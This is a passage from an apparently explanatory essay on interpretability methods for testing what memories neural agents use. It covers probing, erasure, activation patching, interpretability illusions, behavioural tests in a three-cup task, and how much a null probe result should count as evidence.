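Removing directions can damage a network regardless of what they encode, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. In this experiment, BERT could see the words it had to predict, and it got 94 percent of them right before any erasure. The figures in the table are percentages, except for the number of directions.

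| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words right after erasure | Words right after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 kinds | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 kinds | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

A probe could tell where phrases start, but erasing that information didn't hurt BERT's performance, so BERT evidently didn't need it at that layer. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use the information in earlier layers. Across the six properties they tested, they found almost no correlation between how well a probe could decode a property and how much erasing it hurt performance.

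They also conclude that BERT uses grammatical roles, but the evidence for this is weak. BERT has only 768 activations per word at each layer, so removing 738 directions leaves little information of any kind, and removing random directions did nearly as much damage. When BERT had to predict words it couldn't see, its accuracy was 4.7 percent after either kind of removal.

Erasure can also remove information that merely correlates with the property. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the network the erased property as an extra input and retrained its final step. Accuracy recovered to at least 92 percent for every property except grammatical role. There it reached only 74 percent, so erasing grammatical role must have removed other information too. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) describes two methods that remove less unrelated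 information. Mean projection removes one direction per label, and LEACE provably removes all linear information about the property.

Suppose we erase the ball's position from an agent that turns towards the ball as soon as it drops. The agent's heading varies with the ball's position, so the erasure may remove both. If the agent fails afterwards, it may have lost its ability to steer rather than its memory of the ball. Repeating the erasure with transparent cups would help distinguish these cases, because an agent that can still steer should succeed when it can see the ball.

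If the agent still succeeds after the erasure, that doesn't prove it ignores the property. The recurrent networks with an onion code used information that linear probes couldn't decode, contrary to Elazar and colleagues' claim that a network can't use information a probe can't decode. An erasure based on linear probes would leave such a memory largely intact.

### Giving a robot a different past

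We can also replace an agent's memory with one from another run. Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026) did this in *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It*, using robot policies that store parts of their history in a memory bank. In one task, the robot takes a block from a tray and later has to return it to the same tray. They created pairs of histories that began with different trays but ended with the same image, arm position and instruction. They then ran the policy from that moment with each memory and the same random seed.

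With a policy called Mem-0, the action changed between the two memories in all 64 pairs. It favoured the correct tray 73 percent of the time, but it was correct with both memories under all three random seeds in only 20 pairs. In another task, where the robot rearranges two identical blocks on three trays, the action changed in all 24 pairs, yet the robot headed for the same tray with either memory. The average change in movement was about the same in the two tasks (0.054 and 0.059), so a researcher can't tell from its size whether the memory affected the choice of tray. The researcher has to predict which tray each memory should lead to and score the action against that prediction.

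Zhang and colleagues also replaced histories in the middle of ordinary runs. When two policies received a history in which the block came from the other tray, all 48 runs of each policy went to that tray. When the researchers rebuilt the robot's own history instead, 48 runs of one policy and 47 of the other succeeded. This is strong evidence that the robots use their memories. After an early replacement in Mem-0, none of the next movements clearly favoured either tray, although all the runs later went to the one in the new history. A test that scored only the next movement would therefore have missed the effect.

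To find out whether the robot is following a record of the block, a place or a plan, we have to change only part of its history.

### Editing a stored location

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied an agent trained to find cheese in a maze. Its network has 128 maps of the maze about halfway through, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations. In 11 of these maps, high values mark the cheese's position. When the researchers set one of the 32,768 activations to a high value at a different place, the agent often went there instead.

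They also copied the 11 maps from other mazes. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, copying them changed the agent's most likely move at a fork in 11 percent of 200 mazes. When the cheese was elsewhere, doing so changed the move in 40 percent. The maps therefore affect behaviour mostly, but not only, through the cheese's position.

Editing the maps gave only partial control over the agent. On a measure of how likely the agent was to take the path to a chosen square, editing one map scored 0.647 and editing all 11 scored 0.695, but moving the cheese itself scored higher. Other parts of the network must therefore also encode the cheese's position. If a researcher edits one copy of a location and nothing happens, the agent may be following another copy.

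This may also explain a null result in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026). A language model had to move through a grid to a goal, and nonlinear probes on one layer could decode roughly where it and the goal were. Patching single layers at the positions the probes had read had no effect on the model's moves. Patching all the layers at once did change its moves, either at the text describing the grid or just before the model's answer. A patch that has no effect is therefore weak evidence that the agent doesn't use the information.

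### Patches that create their own effect

A patch can also change the network's output through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. Researchers often don't know which direction in the activations carries a property, so they use training to find one. Distributed alignment search, for example, looks for a direction along which patching makes the output follow the run that supplied the patch. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching along a direction found this way can have this problem.

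A network with three hidden activations is enough to show this. Let x be 1 if the ball is on the left and −1 if it is on the right. The network computes

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0·h₁ + 2h₂ + h₃

and the agent goes left if y is positive. Only h₃ carries the ball's position to the output. The network never reads h₁, and h₂ is always zero.

Patching from a left-ball run into a right-ball run along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives h₁ + h₂ the same value as in the left-ball run. The sum rises from −1 to 1, so the patch adds 1 to each activation. The activations change from (−1, 0, −1) to (0, 1, −1), so y is 2 − 1 = 1 and the agent goes left. h₃, the activation that normally guides the agent, still has its right-ball value, even though the patch appears to have moved the remembered ball.

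Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. They test for it by removing the part of the direction that later computations don't use and checking whether the effect survives. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the correct direction can fail this test. In the small network, the correct direction is (0, 0, 1), and removing the unused part reduces its effect to 20 percent. By the same calculation, the misleading direction keeps 40 percent, so the test ranks it above the correct one. If the shortened directions are rescaled to length 1, both keep the full effect and the test can't distinguish them. Wu and colleagues also point out that in Makelov and colleagues' main language experiment, the suspect patches changed the model's answer at most 4.2 percent of the time.

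Wu and colleagues are right about the test, and they regard these directions as real facts about the network. But we want to know what guides the agent when nobody interferes, and h₂ never equals 1 in that case. So it helps to check whether the patched activations resemble ones the network produces by itself.

Many causal interventions produce unnatural activations, according to *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025), which found them with three common methods. Suppose an agent stores its heading as a point on a circle of radius 1. Copying only the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is not on the circle and corresponds to no heading. This may be harmless if later layers use only the angle, but other layers might respond to it in ways they never normally would.

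A patch can falsely suggest that a model relies on a variable, even when the activations it produces are natural. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied how a language model adds two-digit numbers. If the model stored whether to carry a one, changing that in 27 + 64 should turn the answer from 91 into 81. A learned patch could make such changes, but it did so by combining two separate directions. One distinguishes sums that need a carry from those that don't, and the other raises or lowers the answer by ten. When Sutter and colleagues erased both, the model still got 98.8 percent of sums right, compared with 99.1 percent before. They acknowledge that the model may have compensated for the loss, but it didn't depend on the supposed carry.

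In the cup task, a learned patch could similarly combine a direction that distinguishes left from right drops with another that makes the agent turn. The agent would then seem to steer by a record of the ball, even if it normally steers by something else.

It is useful to compare a learned direction's effect with that of copying the whole state at the same place, which involves no training. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, found that learned directions often change a language model's output more than the whole state does. In one model, a learned direction had three times the effect of the whole state on a film-review task. This can happen because the rest of the state may have the opposite effect. If the direction moves the output by 3 and the rest moves it by −2, the whole state moves it by 1. Most of the excess disappeared when they stopped rewarding larger effects during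 training, so a larger learned effect isn't better evidence. But the comparison wouldn't catch every false result, because in the network with three activations, the misleading direction has exactly the same effect as the whole state.

### Matching any network to any algorithm

Researchers sometimes try to show that a network implements a whole algorithm, such as "store the ball's place, update it when a cup moves, then go there". They look for a mapping between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables, then change a variable in both the network and the algorithm and compare the outputs. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the mapping can take any form, researchers can match any network to any algorithm that solves the same task.

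The proof makes several assumptions, chiefly that the network solves the task, that different inputs produce different activations in every layer, and that each layer can lead to every possible output. A flexible enough mapping can then itself carry out the algorithm that the researcher attributes to the network, by recovering the input from the activations, computing the algorithm's answer, and selecting activations that produce that answer.

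This also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues trained nonlinear mappings that perfectly matched language models with random weights, which can't do the task, to an algorithm for working out who receives something in a sentence. The theorem guarantees only that a mapping exists, not that it can be learned or will work on new inputs. But the researchers scored their trained mappings on held-out examples, so testing on new inputs isn't enough by itself to rule out such misleading matches.

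*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) accepts that, without limits on the mapping, almost every network implements every algorithm. Researchers therefore need to limit the mapping in advance and also test it on a random network. They often choose linear mappings, but even these can create false matches, as they did for the model that seemed to carry a one.

### Four agents that fetch the ball

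Changing the agent's situation avoids some of these problems because it doesn't require choosing a direction or a mapping. Suppose an agent nearly always finds the ball in a version of the three-cup task where the cups can slide. The ball drops under the left cup, and after a delay the agent goes to one of the cups. It could succeed with any of four kinds of memory.

| What the agent keeps | Turn the agent round | Move the closed cup in view | Change the goal to avoiding the ball | Reset the hidden state |
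|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored object location | Ball's cup | Ball's cup | An empty cup | Guesses |
| Stored movement plan | Off by the turn | Ball's old place | Ball's cup | Guesses |
| Memory in body pose | Off by the turn | Ball's old place | Ball's cup | Ball's cup |
| Last-seen-place rule | Ball's cup | Ball's old place | An empty cup | Guesses |

These predictions assume that nothing in view reveals where the ball is, and that each agent has only the memory named in its row.

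In the turning test, the researcher turns the agent, which sees the scene move as it turns. We assume that an agent using a stored location or a last-seen place corrects for the turn and still reaches the ball. An agent following a movement plan, such as "turn 30 degrees left, then go forward", carries it out from the new heading, so its direction is off by the angle of the turn. An agent that uses its pose goes forward and is off by the same angle.

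**Moving the cup.** The researcher holds the agent still and swaps the left cup, which hides the ball, with the middle one. An agent that updates the ball's location will then look in the middle, while one that relies on where it last saw the ball, the movements it had planned or its heading will look on the left. If the agent were free to move during the swap, it could turn to keep facing the cup and then use its pose to find the ball.

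Suppose we change the goal, so that the agent now has to lift an empty cup. Agents that store the ball's place, in either of the two ways, can use it to avoid the ball, assuming they have learned both goals. The other two agents have only a plan or a direction to follow, and both lead to the ball.

The researcher resets the hidden state to its starting value just before the agent moves. This erases the location, the plan and the last-seen place, so agents that rely on them find the ball a third of the time, but it doesn't affect the heading. The timing matters because an agent can refill its memory from later observations, as the robots did after Zhang and colleagues cleared their memory banks.

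Each manipulation also needs a control version with transparent cups, to check that the agent can still reach a ball in plain view.

No two rows in the table are identical, but two pairs of rows differ on only one test. Only moving the cup distinguishes a stored object location from the last-seen-place rule, and only the reset distinguishes a movement plan from a pose. For each row, there is also another mechanism that would give the same results on all four tests.

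| Row | Another agent with the same results | What might separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Stored object location | Tracks the cup it should open or avoid, but not the ball | Show that the cup is empty and see whether the agent looks elsewhere |
| Stored movement plan | Has a record of the ball but stopped using it once it had a plan | Edit the record before the plan forms |
| Memory in body pose | Has a movement plan stored somewhere the reset didn't reach | Reset everything the network carries |
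| Last-seen-place rule | Has a record of the ball but expects it to stay behind when its cup moves | Roll the ball behind a screen and see whether the agent looks further along its path |

The second and fourth doubles matter most here because both have a record of the ball. A probe might find that record while a behavioural test might suggest there is none, and both results would be accurate within the limits of what each test measures.

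### What a null result needs

If an agent reliably finds the ball, a probe can't show that the agent keeps no information about where the ball is. An experimenter can save the agent's internal state, pose and surroundings after the drop, run the agent forward from there, and note which cup it chooses. If the agent succeeds 90 percent of the time, its choice identifies the ball's cup 90 percent of the time. A trained probe that does no better than chance on the same saved information has therefore missed information about the ball's location. A null result can support only a narrower claim, for example that the hidden state doesn't contain the ball's position, or that nothing in the network follows a moving cup.

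Even the narrower claim requires a positive control, in which the same probe is applied to a network known to hold the property. A researcher could train a second agent of the same design with an extra output that must report the ball's position at random moments during the delay. If its reports are correct, its activations must contain the position. If the probe fails on this network too, its failure on the first is not evidence that the position is absent there.

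The probe's success on the control is encouraging, but the extra training may make the ball's position unusually easy to read, as it may have done in Simmons-Edler and colleagues' foraging agents. So a researcher can also add the position to recorded activations in several forms and at several strengths, and check which ones the probe can recover.

Zhang and colleagues ran similar checks on their test of robot memory. A controller designed to use the correct memory got a perfect score on 48 pairs. When they used a single action for both memories, the score was zero, as it should be.

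The search also has to cover the ways a probe can miss information, so it has to try positions relative to the room, the agent and the cups, use both linear and nonlinear probes, and read every layer and store at each step from the drop to the choice. A search this large can produce many false positives. With three frames of reference, 20 layers and ten time steps, there are 600 probes, and about 30 would pass a 5 percent significance test by chance. Any positive result therefore needs to be confirmed on new episodes.

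Finally, the test needs enough data to rule out an effect large enough to matter. If a probe for the three cups scores 34 percent on 300 held-out episodes, the 95 percent interval runs from about 29 to 39 percent, which rules out all but a weak signal. Zhang and colleagues set a margin in advance. They would conclude that an irrelevant detour in a robot's history had no effect on its choice only if the whole 90 percent interval for the difference lay within 10 percentage points of zero.

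### When a probe can't tell two states apart

An agent may treat two situations differently even when a probe gives the same output for both, because the agent doesn't have to use its activations in the way the probe does.

A linear probe for three cups computes three scores, Wh + b. Any change v to h with Wv = 0 leaves all three scores the same. If h has 512 numbers, it can change in at least 509 independent directions without affecting the scores. The policy has its own weights and may respond to any of these changes.

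Suppose an agent uses two numbers. The first, h₁, is 1 if the ball fell on the left and −1 if it fell on the right. The second, h₂, is 1 if the cups are where they were and −1 if the left and right cups have traded places. The agent goes left when h₁h₂ is positive and right when it is negative. A probe for where the ball fell reads only h₁:

| State (h₁, h₂) | Probe's output | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|
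| (1, 1) | Left | Left |
| (1, −1) | Left | Right |

The probe is correct both times, yet the agent goes to opposite cups.

To show that the agent treats two states alike, we have to put one in place of the other and run the policy forward. Grant and colleagues define a change v as behaviourally null for a set of states X if

ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in X

where ψ is everything the network computes after that point. The conclusion then holds only for the states in X and the output that ψ measures. In Zhang and colleagues' task with two blocks, the two memories led to the same tray but different movements, so whether the robot treated them alike depends on which of these we count. Two memories might also lead to the same choice now and to different choices if the goal changes, so the test should include later goals as well.

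### How much a null result should change our minds

Suppose we start out thinking it equally likely that the hidden state does or doesn't contain the ball's position. Positive controls suggest that our probe detects the position 70 percent of the time when it is there. The probe also reports it 20 percent of the time when it isn't, perhaps by reading the agent's pose. By Bayes' rule,

P(present | null) = (0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.15 / 0.55 ≈ 0.27

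P(present | positive) = (0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.35 / 0.45 ≈ 0.78

A null result therefore leaves about a one in four chance that the position is there, which is too high to show absence. If the probe detected it 95 percent of the time, that chance would fall to 6 percent. But establishing such a high detection rate takes many control networks. Even if a probe succeeded on all ten, its true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 74 percent.

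The conclusion also depends on the starting probability. If the agent reliably finds the ball, and the researcher has ruled out that it uses its pose or surroundings as memory, we might start at 0.9. The same null result would then lower the probability to 0.77.

Similar probes tend to fail for the same reason, so their results can't be multiplied together as if they were independent. If three probes did make independent errors, three nulls would lower the probability that the network stores the object's position from 0.5 to 0.05. But if the network stores the position in a form that weighted sums can't recover, training a second and third linear probe won't help.

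Suppose that when the position is present, it has a 25 percent chance of being in a form no linear probe can read. Otherwise, each probe independently misses it about 7 percent of the time, so each probe's overall miss rate is still 30 percent. Suppose also that false positives have a shared cause, so the probes always agree when the position is absent.

| Nulls in a row | P(present), independent errors | P(present), mostly shared errors |
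|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.24 |

If the probes fail for the same reasons, a second null result barely changes the probability that the representation is absent, and a third adds almost nothing. We would learn more from a test that fails for different reasons than from another linear probe. One such test is to copy the whole hidden state between runs with the ball in different places.
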